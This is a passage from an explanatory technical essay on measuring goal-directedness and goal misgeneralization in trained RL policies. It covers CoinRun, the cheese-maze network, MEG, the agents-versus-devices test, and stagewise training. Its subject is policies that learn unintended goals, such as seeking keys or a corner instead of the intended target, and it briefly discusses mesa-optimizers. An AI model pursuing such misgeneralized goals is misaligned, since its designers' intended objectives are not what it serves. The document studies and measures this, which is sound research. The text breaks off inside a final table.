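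MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prove a theorem that explains why ordinary behaviour can't show whether an attractor is a goal. They score a policy for an outcome by how well assuming that the policy pursues the outcome predicts its actions. Suppose the actions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, so that once the intermediate outcome is known, the actions give no further information about the later one. The policy then scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. For example, an agent that pursues an outcome next week must also appear to pursue whatever it needs tomorrow to reach that outcome. The paper calls such intermediate outcomes pseudo-terminal goals.

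An analyst can test whether an attractor is a goal by removing what makes it useful. If the analyst fits a battery that never runs down, a robot that pursues clean floors should stop visiting the dock, while one that pursues the dock should still go there. The robot's battery sensor has to register the change, or even a robot that pursues clean floors would keep visiting the dock. The keys-and-chests agent faced a similar test when it had more keys than it could use, and it kept collecting them. The policy had come to pursue keys for their own sake, though they had been a means to an end in training.

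### Goals that leave no fixed attractor

Some goals have no place where a successful policy would come to rest. A map of final states then shows little or nothing of the goal:

| Goal | What the final states show | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Go ever further | A common endpoint only where something stops the agent | Remove the barrier, push the agent back, and see whether it regains the lost ground |
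| Avoid something | No common endpoint, only a gap around the thing avoided | Bring the thing closer, and compare with runs in which the policy can't see it |
| Reach a target once | Wherever the agent happens to go afterwards | Record the first visit to the target, and compare its timing with a random policy's |

Analysts can miss a real goal when they test a state that normally ends the episode by letting the episode continue. If touching the coin no longer ended the level, a policy that pursued the coin might touch it and then move away. An analyst who expected the policy to stay would wrongly conclude that the coin was not its goal. Analysts should therefore record the places the policy visits during each run as well as where it ends up.

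The analyst can often recover an attractor by describing the state differently. A policy that runs right may settle at a steady speed, and one that avoids a monster may stay at least some minimum distance away. For a target that the agent has to reach once, the analyst can add a marker to the state that switches on at the first visit and stays on. However, this also makes it easier to mistake an attractor for a goal. A policy that wanders at random through a small maze will eventually switch the marker on too, so the analyst still needs to compare the trained policy with a random one.

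### The cat at the empty mousehole

Philosophers ran into similar difficulties when they tried to define purpose by convergence. R. B. Braithwaite's 1953 account, for example, relied mainly on plasticity. Israel Scheffler raised two objections to such accounts at the end of the 1950s. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses the version of these objections that Scheffler published in 1963.

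The first objection is that the goal object may be missing. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse ever comes out. If a goal is an outcome that the behaviour reaches, catching a mouse can't be the cat's goal.

The second objection is that too many goals fit if the account no longer requires success. The cat's crouching fits hunting a mouse or hunting a bird. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared nearby, although it isn't crouching there to get cream.

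The most common reply to the missing-mouse problem is that the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if it would have caught one had one appeared. Tugby argues that simple versions of this counterfactual test have counterexamples. If the cat's owner offered it salmon just as the mouse appeared, the cat would leave the mouse alone, even though it had been hunting until then. A bird of prey that tries to kill but always misses slightly would reliably wound its prey, so the test would wrongly identify wounding as its goal.

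Such counterfactuals are easier to test with a simulated policy than with a cat. The analyst can restore the exact state in which the policy was waiting, including its memory, and add a mouse but no salmon. The bird's case is harder. If something in the environment causes the misses, such as confusing shadows, the analyst can remove the cause and see whether the outcome changes. But if the policy itself always misses in the same way, its behaviour may be identical to that of a policy that aims to wound.

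Tugby points out that saying the cat would catch the mouse "unless some obstacle prevented it" makes the counterfactual trivial if anything that would prevent the catch counts as an obstacle. In attractor analysis, an analyst could similarly excuse any failed prediction by blaming an obstacle. Analysts can avoid this by deciding before the runs which obstacles the policy should be able to overcome.

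The bowl of cream is less of a problem if the analyst wants to know what a policy pursues in general rather than at one moment. A cat that goes after both mice and cream may be pursuing food, and the analyst can find out which it prefers by offering both. To explain why the cat is crouching, the analyst can compare how well each goal predicts that behavior. Waiting silently in front of a hole is a good way to catch a mouse but a poor way to get cream. This comparison uses every action along the way, so it can provide evidence about a goal even if the policy never reaches it.

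### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns such a comparison into a calculation. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. A stone's path is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is a clear case for attributing a goal. Describing the network directly takes a huge list of numbers, while the goal of winning at go is short to state and predicts a great deal of the network's behavior.

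The calculation compares two explanations of a path τ, which records what the system observed and did. An agent chooses actions because they lead to a goal. A device follows a rule that maps what it has observed and done to an action, without reference to any goal. Langosco and colleagues apply the test in four steps:

1. List the possible reward functions R, and give each a prior probability η(R), which is its probability before anyone looks at the path.
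2. For each R, work out the best action in every state, and calculate how probable the path would be for an agent that usually takes it.
3. List the possible devices d, give each a prior probability η(d), and calculate how probable the path would be for each of them.
4. Average within each group, weighting by the priors, and compare the two averages.

The averages are the two mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the reward functions,

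p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over the devices.

If agents and devices are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

The calculation allows for imperfect agents, which take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and it averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Devices in the original experiments react only to their last move and the kind of cell in front of them.

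For example, suppose a system takes ten steps to the right across empty cells, and under one of four possible goals, every step is the only best action. An agent with that goal takes all ten steps with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε. The goal has a prior of 1/4, so p_agt is about 1/44 if the other goals fit too badly to matter. The device is in the same situation at every step. If all ways of dividing probability among its four moves are equally likely beforehand, it steps right ten times with probability 1/286. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore 286/(286 + 44), or about 87 per cent.

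Orseau and colleagues tried the method on paths that they could specify themselves, in a gridworld with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The table gives the negative logarithm of each mixture's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation:

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
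| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The circling path matters most for attractor analysis because it is a stable cycle that a simple rule explains far better than any of the four goals does. A simple rule also explains the path that turns at walls, though that path might look like the behaviour of a system that wants to avoid them. For the path that switches balloons, the agent explanation scores better than the device explanation only because the researchers allowed agents to change goals. Without this allowance, its score is 92.1, which is worse than the device's.

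### Telling the wrong goal from no goal

Langosco and colleagues use the two mixtures to define goal misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its paths. They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 gridworld, where any accessible square could be the goal:

| Type of path | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
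|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralized goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The numbers in the middle columns are again negative logarithms. For the misgeneralizing policy, the difference of 15.9 means the path is about 8 million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The policy's low reward therefore comes from pursuing the wrong square. For the capability failure, neither explanation predicts the path well, but the device explanation is about 14 times as probable.

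The researchers generated these paths with simple programs instead of taking them from trained policies. The misgeneralizing paths follow the shortest route to the old goal from a random start. In the capability failures, the agent moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses a memorized route, which it then follows to the goal. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation sorts clear cases correctly. A trained policy that takes detours, hesitates or gets stuck only occasionally could be much harder to classify.

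### How the priors decide close cases

The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a possible goal. In the example of ten steps to the right, suppose there are 400 possible goals instead of four, and still only one fits. That goal's prior falls to 1/400, p_agt falls to about 1/4,400, and the probability of an agent drops from 87 to 6 per cent, even though the path is the same. A longer path with well-chosen turns can outweigh this difference, but a short one can't.

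The list of goals can also omit the right one. If it contains only squares, as in the gridworld of Langosco and colleagues, it leaves out moving ever further right and staying away from something. The test could then misclassify a policy with such a goal as a device, which can also happen when using a map of final states.

The choice of devices matters just as much. A device whose only input is the cell in front of it can follow a winding route to a distant square only by luck, whereas one that also takes its position as input can follow any fixed route, because a rule can prescribe a move for every square. Allowing position-based devices would make the device explanation of the misgeneralizing policy much more competitive, depending on their prior probability.

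Orseau and colleagues consider a more general prior, which gives a device more weight the shorter the program that describes it. But a planning program with a built-in goal is itself a device, so the device explanation can be worse than the agent explanation by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of the planner. If the prior also penalizes programs that take long to run, it may have the opposite problem of making everything look like an agent. They suggest correcting for this with an extra penalty on complicated goals. Even a very general prior doesn't remove the need for a choice, so they present the probability that a system is an agent as relative to an observer.

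An analyst can solve a small gridworld separately for every possible goal, but in larger environments this quickly takes too much computation. Langosco and colleagues mention training a policy on each candidate reward and calculating how likely it is to produce the observed path, but they consider this intractable. Each of their training runs took about 30 hours on a GPU, so 100 candidate rewards would take about 3,000 hours. They also acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that systems made up of several agents don't fit the division into agents and devices.

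### Measuring a goal against random behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues avoid priors over devices by comparing a goal with random behaviour. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, takes a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value. It asks how well a policy's actions fit the hypothesis that the policy tries to achieve high U with some degree of competence. To represent each degree of competence, the measure uses the most random policy that achieves a given average utility, so that it assumes nothing else about the behaviour. For a policy π that chooses among k actions at each step,

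MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/k))].

Here π_β is the model policy, and β sets how consistently it prefers better actions. E is the expectation over the states s and actions a that π produces, and the sum runs over the steps. The measure is the gain in predictive accuracy over a guess that all actions are equally likely.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy does the same, so the average log probability it gives the mouse's actions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, MEG is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

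A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MEG can therefore detect avoidance, which leaves no fixed attractor. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the cheese, because it gets the cheese only half the time, as a random mouse would. The left-hand end is still an attractor, and the mouse would score high for being there. MEG tests only the goal or set of goals it is given, so the analyst has to choose the right variables.

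The score also handles some passive attractors well. A policy scores zero for any outcome its actions can't affect. For example, if everything in an environment ends up at the bottom of a valley whatever the policy does, the policy scores zero for reaching the bottom.

A policy also gets a lower goal-directedness score when the goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 gridworld with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because more policies would reach it even if they weren't optimised to. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The policy went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its path better. A large attractor may likewise contain a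 smaller target that the policy pursues.

MEG differs from the agents-and-devices test mainly in leaving simple rules out of the competing explanations. A policy that always presses the right-hand key would get the maximum score for moving right on open ground. The agents-and-devices test includes that rule but can still favor the agent explanation. In the example with four goals, such a policy might have produced the ten steps to the right.

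MEG also trivially gives any deterministic policy the maximum score if the utility function can refer to actions, because the function can reward exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over outcomes instead of actions. A low score may then mean only that the analyst chose the wrong outcomes.

Another weakness is that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the policy actually meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move may therefore end up in different parts of the environment and receive very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the usual situations, but they leave this to future work. They also warn that computing MEG may be intractable for large problems, and they tested it only on small gridworlds.

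### Different rewards, same behaviour

Correctly concluding that a policy has a goal may not determine a single reward function. For example, in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a neural network to predict the reward in a gridworld where the agent has to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches a goal block, and so covers it, and 0 otherwise.

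The network learned a different rule, which gave a reward of 1 if no goal block was visible after the move and 0 if one was. In ordinary play, the two rules agree, because the block disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it. Artificial images revealed the difference. With the block removed, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two blocks, one of them covered by the agent, the output was close to 0, although the true reward was 1.

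Policies trained on the true and the learned reward nevertheless earned almost identical returns, even in a new environment with two goal blocks. There, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent covered a block and slightly negative otherwise, so reaching a block was still the best option. The researchers point out that an object that destroyed all goal blocks would separate the two rewards. An agent maximizing the learned reward would go to the destroyer, while one maximizing the true reward would go to a block. An analyst who never thought of such an object could map the attractors correctly in both environments and still not know which reward the policy reflected.

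Other pairs of rewards remain indistinguishable in every environment. Reward shaping adds a bonus to each step from state s to state s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns a number to each state, called its potential, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future reward at each step. Over a run of T steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, so the total bonus is

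γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the six-cell corridor, suppose that reaching cell 6 gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and each cell's potential is ten times its number. Shaping then adds 10 to the reward for each step right and subtracts 10 for each step left. A run from cell 2 to cell 6 collects a total bonus of 40, however often the agent turns back. Since this total is the same for every such run, shaping doesn't change which run is best, even though someone who looked only at the individual rewards would conclude that the agent should care mostly about moving right.

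The two rewards are equivalent only if the last term is the same for all runs. Designers can ensure this by giving every final state a potential of zero. In endless runs with discounting, the term shrinks to zero. If a run can stop early in any cell, the bonus favours cells further to the right, and the two rewards are no longer equivalent.

An attractor analysis should therefore describe the effective goal by what the policy brings about, for example "reaches the block by any open route", and leave open which of the equivalent rewards explains the behavior.

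### Robust convergence or an internal goal

One view is that a goal is just robust convergence, whatever happens inside the system. This makes goals testable and allows very different systems to share them. It also fits the fact that a policy's consequences depend on what it does. If a policy reliably heads for the goal-destroying object, the blocks disappear whether or not the network represents that outcome.

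AlphaGo's network is evidence for this view, because it can play Go well without searching through possible moves. Langosco and colleagues also stress that goal misgeneralization doesn't require a learned search process, and that their experiments don't demonstrate one. If only systems that search could have goals, the competent agent that ran past the coin might not have had a goal, and analysts would need another term for its behavior.

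The alternative view is that a goal requires an internal representation or search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system, and calls a trained model that does this a mesa-optimizer. On this view, the marble has no goal, because it doesn't search for anything. The cat can still have the mouse as its goal when the mouse is missing, because it can represent a mouse that isn't there.

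The internal view may also give better predictions in unfamiliar situations. Suppose one policy has memorized a good move for every square of a maze, while another plans a route to the exit. They may have the same attractors and basins in that maze. If the analyst opens a shortcut, the planner can use it, but the memorized moves stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that examining a network's algorithm could identify the outcomes it pursues in a way that is more robust to changing conditions, but they considered behavioural methods more practical at the time.

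Internal evidence also has problems. Tugby notes that it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally represent their goals. A representation may also have little influence on behaviour, as when the CoinRun agent walked on through the wall that its critic rated highly. To identify a goal inside a network, researchers therefore have to show that changing the representation changes where the policy goes. They have tried to do this with channels that track the cheese in a maze-running network.

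Tugby explores a third possibility, that goal-directedness is a real property of a system, like fragility in a glass. Counterfactuals about what the system would do are then signs of the property, not its definition. This fits the way analysts use perturbations, because a single test can mislead them about a goal, just as a fragile glass can survive a fall if it is well packed.

Bedau instead thinks that goal-directedness also requires value. On this view, a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl can be part of a goal-directed system if it benefits someone, such as a person using the marble to check whether a surface is steady. This requirement is hard to apply to trained policies, because an agent that runs past the coin may benefit neither itself nor its designer, yet researchers want to know what it pursues precisely because nobody wanted it to pursue that.

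An effective goal requires more than convergence but less than internal search. The policy's own actions must produce the convergence and adapt when the usual means fail, but the policy doesn't have to represent the outcome it brings about. The memorized moves in the maze meet this standard when the agent is moved to another square, but not when a wall blocks the remembered route. The planner meets it in both cases if it can see the wall.

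## When the attractor changes with context or training

Some policies end up at an object in one environment and at a fixed place in another, so no goal with a single destination fits them in every environment. The analyst should first run such a policy several times in the same environment, since a policy that samples its actions may end in different places by chance. If the endpoint still depends on the environment, the analyst has to find out which features of the environment predict the endpoint and whether the policy's training explains the switch.

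### Cheese in some mazes, the corner in others

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies such a policy in the game where a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks for this game. During network n's training, the cheese was always on a random free square in the top right n × n squares of the maze. The n = 1 network is the policy that ignored moved cheese and ran to the corner. The paper concentrates on the n = 5 network, which has 3.5 million parameters.

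The researchers ran this policy once in each of 10,000 mazes, with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route from the start to the cheese and one to the corner. The square where the two routes diverge is called the decision square. The researchers discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in its usual 5-by-5 region, which left 5,239 runs. In these remaining mazes, a policy that walked straight to the corner would never touch the cheese, so accidental successes are less of a problem than in CoinRun.

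The policy reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the runs. To predict which ones, Mini and colleagues tried 11 measurements of the maze and kept three whose effects never changed direction when they refitted the model on different parts of the data:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

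The policy was less likely to reach the cheese as each of the three distances increased. A logistic regression on these distances, which turns their weighted sum into a probability, predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes not used to fit it. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, so the regression makes about 38 per cent fewer errors.

Most of the information comes from how far the cheese is from its usual place. Leaving out that distance lowers accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the other two lowers it by less than one point. The straight-line distance to the cheese is still interesting because a mouse can't walk through walls, so an efficient cheese-seeker would care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence from the other networks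 is mixed. In all 13 networks with n from 3 to 15, more steps and a greater distance from the corner made cheese-seeking less likely, but a greater straight-line distance from the decision square did so in only nine.

A regression shows only that the distances correlate with the policy's choice. Mini and colleagues also compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different path lengths, and the policy was far less likely to pursue the cheese in the maze with the longer path. This comparison perturbs the environment by changing one predictor at a time, and the natural next step would be to repeat it in many mazes.

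The regression also treats all runs that miss the cheese as the same outcome, but in some mazes the policy reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. An analyst should count these runs separately, since they may indicate a third attractor or a failure of competence.

### Swapping and editing the cheese signal

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the screen. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. To check whether the policy uses this information, they replaced the activity of only these 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze.

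If the channels affect behaviour only by tracking the cheese, replacing their activity with activity from another maze should often redirect the mouse when the cheese there is in a different place, and change nothing when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11 per cent when they matched. The new position may call for the same first move as the old one, so the 40 per cent isn't a success rate. The 11 per cent shows that the channels also carry some other information that affects the policy.

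The effect looks much smaller across the whole maze. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by 1.26 per cent with different cheese positions and by 0.88 per cent with the same position. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent, so their effect did not depend on the cheese in the same way. The smaller effect may be partly because most squares lie in corridors, where there is only one sensible way to go, whereas a change of destination ought to show at the decision square.

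Mini and colleagues then edited the signal by hand, setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value at a chosen place in one channel. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the target, as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct path to a target. On 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. These are probabilities per step, so ten steps at 0.695 each would give about a 2.6 per cent chance of following the whole path without a detour, although the mouse could still arrive after one. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any edit, so the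 network must also use cheese information that the 11 channels don't carry.

These experiments meet the standard for internal evidence better than the CoinRun critic does, because changing the representation changes where the policy goes. But the signal they identify is for the cheese's position, and a policy could use it to pursue more than one kind of goal.

### Choosing between two objects

A policy's destination can also depend on what it learned before its last round of training. Brown and Young investigated this with agents that learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape. The training goals were black, red or blue crosses, pluses, diamonds or rings. Twelve agents trained on one goal each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second goal, which made 96 more. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. Another 190 agents had an unrewarded object in the maze during some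 of their training, for a total of 298.

The tests added green and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes for each pair, in mazes containing both objects, for a total of 27,600 episodes per agent. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

They summarised these preferences with Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

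P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 200 points means a 76 per cent chance of winning. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, then A must beat C 91 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs. When near-ties were excluded, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training didn't reward consistent choices between objects, so this regularity is a real finding, but it doesn't require a sophisticated policy. A policy that moved towards whatever looked most like its training goal would also produce consistent scores.

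In terms of attractors, the experiment measures which object more runs end at, averaged over random mazes and starting squares. It doesn't test whether an agent returns to its chosen object after someone pushes it away, or takes a detour when a wall appears. The scores are evidence that the agent prefers one object, but weaker evidence that it persists in pursuing that object.

Training history had three main effects. First, early preferences persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross favoured blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross. Second, when the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive than a single round of training would have made it. Third, the new feature in the second goal gained less. An agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than an agent that started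 with the red cross.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young explain all three effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters:

1. Describe each object by a vector φ, which has a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The ten entries stand for four colours and six shapes.
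2. Give the object the value v = φ · Sw, where w holds the ten changing numbers and S is a fixed matrix. The matrix makes some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another.
3. Predict that an agent offered objects a and b reaches a first with probability e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate training on a goal by adjusting w to increase p + τh(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal, h(p) is a bonus for randomness and τ sets the size of the bonus.
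5. Begin the second stage of training with the w that the first stage produced.

The bonus stops the goal's value from growing for ever. With only the goal in the maze, p = e^v / (e^v + 1), and the slope of h at p is −v. The objective therefore stops increasing when 1 − τv = 0, or v = 1/τ. If the goal's value is still below 1/τ at the start of a stage, training has to make up the shortfall:

w′ = w + ((1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ.

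In the simplest case, S has no effect and the goal's two features share the shortfall equally. Suppose that 1/τ is 2 and all values start at zero. The table gives the value of each feature after training:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 1 when its training begins, because red is. Only half the usual shortfall remains, so cross gains 0.5 instead of 1, red rises to 1.5, and diamond keeps its value. Reversing the stages swaps the values of cross and diamond. If the first goal were a blue diamond, it would share no feature with the red cross, and all four features would end at 1 in either order. Brown and Young found the same pattern in the real agents: order had a strong effect only if the goals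 shared a feature.

The full model has 57 constants, which the researchers fitted to the agents' recorded choices. They compared it with simpler versions by a measure of prediction error that is zero for a perfect forecast:

| Model | Held-out training histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
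| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The version that uses only the last stage is clearly worse, so an analyst who knows only an agent's final training goal lacks useful information. Ignoring the order of the stages makes predictions only slightly worse on held-out histories, even though order matters for some pairs of goals. The right-hand column shows the harder test, because the model had not been trained on any two-stage agents before making those predictions.

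The full model, fitted to all the data, picked the object that an agent reached more often in 87.7 per cent of clear cases, or 79.0 per cent excluding episodes where the agent reached neither. Using a separate score for each agent and object reduces the error on the full data from the model's 0.151 to 0.092, but such scores can only describe agents already tested.

### Colour or shape?

Two experiments seem to contradict each other on whether agents recognise a goal by its colour or its shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, not counting those in which the red line lay on the only route. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape was usually stronger than colour. Their agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, although the one trained on a red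 diamond strongly preferred red and only weakly preferred diamonds.

The agent in the original test may often have chosen the gem because the gem was the only object it could see. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) sampled 100 levels and found that this made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20 per cent of the time.

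Researchers trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler 5-by-5 maze where both objects were always visible. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and the training levels. Most then strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the original preference persisted in this corrected setup. However, several equally competent agents had no preference.

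Replacing the red line with a green one changed the result again, and many agents now preferred the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how computers encode colour. Yellow combines full red and full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the red channel can see a yellow gem but may miss a green line, while one that relies on the green channel can see both. That the second agent chooses the line suggests that shape also matters.

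To test this explanation, the researchers offered the agents a red line and a green line on black backgrounds. About as many agents preferred red as green. How strongly each agent preferred one line over the other accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how the same agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line. The channel therefore explains much of the apparent preference for colour, but not all. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line, which shows up in only one channel on a black background. These agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

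| Study | Training goal | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Yellow line | Yellow gem preferred to red line, 89% of 102 runs |
| Brown and Young | 12 coloured shapes | Shape usually stronger than colour |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Yellow line | Preference depends on the colour channel and the random seed |

Object size may explain part of the disagreement. In the largest mazes of the original game, a visible line or gem covers only one to four pixels of the agent's view, which leaves almost no shape to recognise. Brown and Young drew every object in a 16-by-16-pixel square. Their networks also had a different structure, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of size.

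The results on random seeds also limit conclusions about individual agents. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Their averages over many training histories are fairly reliable, because seed effects should largely cancel out. But a difference between two particular agents might disappear if someone retrained both with new seeds.

### How training variety moves the attractor

Even a few training levels that separate the coin from the end of the level can change what a CoinRun policy pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. A share of 2 per cent was enough to reduce goal misgeneralization greatly, and higher shares reduced it further.

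In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20 per cent, and it learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. They also made the coin invisible and tested the agent from ordinary training. Over 1,000 episodes, it earned almost the same reward as with a visible coin, which is strong evidence that it touched coins only by accident.

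The maze policy needed more variety in training than the coin policy did. Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear from 1 to 16 squares on each side. Performance with randomly placed cheese improved steadily, but the policy kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained with a region five squares wide, which is 20 per cent of the width of a full-size maze. That percentage was enough for the coin, but this policy still sometimes ran to the corner. An analyst can't assume that a given amount of variety will have the same effect in another game.

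Training must also include situations in which the candidate goals call for different behavior. In another gridworld by Shah and colleagues, the agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and shields protect it from attack. The best policy is to seek shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples properly. The intended goal here depends on context, so a change of destination does not by itself show that training went wrong.

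Training on random levels doesn't always prevent goal misgeneralization. In the gridworlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), policies trained this way still misgeneralized, while policies trained on levels selected by regret (the reward a policy misses) were more robust.

The attractor can also move during a single training run. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents to find cheese in an open 11-by-11 room. In a fixed share of episodes, the cheese lay at a random place, and in the others it lay in the top left corner. Many agents went through three stages:

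1. The agent moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees.
2. It heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if this doesn't lengthen the route.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is.

The agent's behaviour changed fairly suddenly from one stage to the next and was stable for long periods within each stage. An analyst who tested the same network at different times would find different attractors, each of which might look final. When the cheese was in the corner in every training episode, the agent kept going to the corner. The stages in which the agent favoured the corner didn't occur when the cheese was always placed at random. With 60 or 70 per cent random placement and very little discounting of future reward, agents skipped the second stage.

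Elliott and colleagues explain the stages with an idealised model of learning that weighs regret against complexity. Their measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, is lower when many nearby settings of a network's parameters work almost equally well. Suppose a more complex policy raises this coefficient by Δλ and lowers regret by ΔG. The ideal learner then switches to it after about n episodes, where

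n / ln n = Δλ / ΔG.

If the ratio on the right is 100, the switch comes at about 647 episodes. Doubling the benefit of switching, through more random cheese placement, halves the ratio to 50 and moves the switch to about 282 episodes. In the real networks, estimated complexity did rise sharply as the agents changed stage. Nobody has yet derived how closely ordinary training follows the ideal learner, so the formula explains the direction of the effect better than its timing.

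### One goal, several goals or none

Researchers can describe the cheese policy in at least three ways, which make different predictions:

| Description | Explanation of the maze results | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One goal that depends on context | The policy seeks the cheese under certain conditions and the corner otherwise | No simple condition predicts its choice in new mazes |
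| Several competing goals | Cheese and corner both attract it, and the stronger attraction wins | Weakening one attraction always weakens the other |
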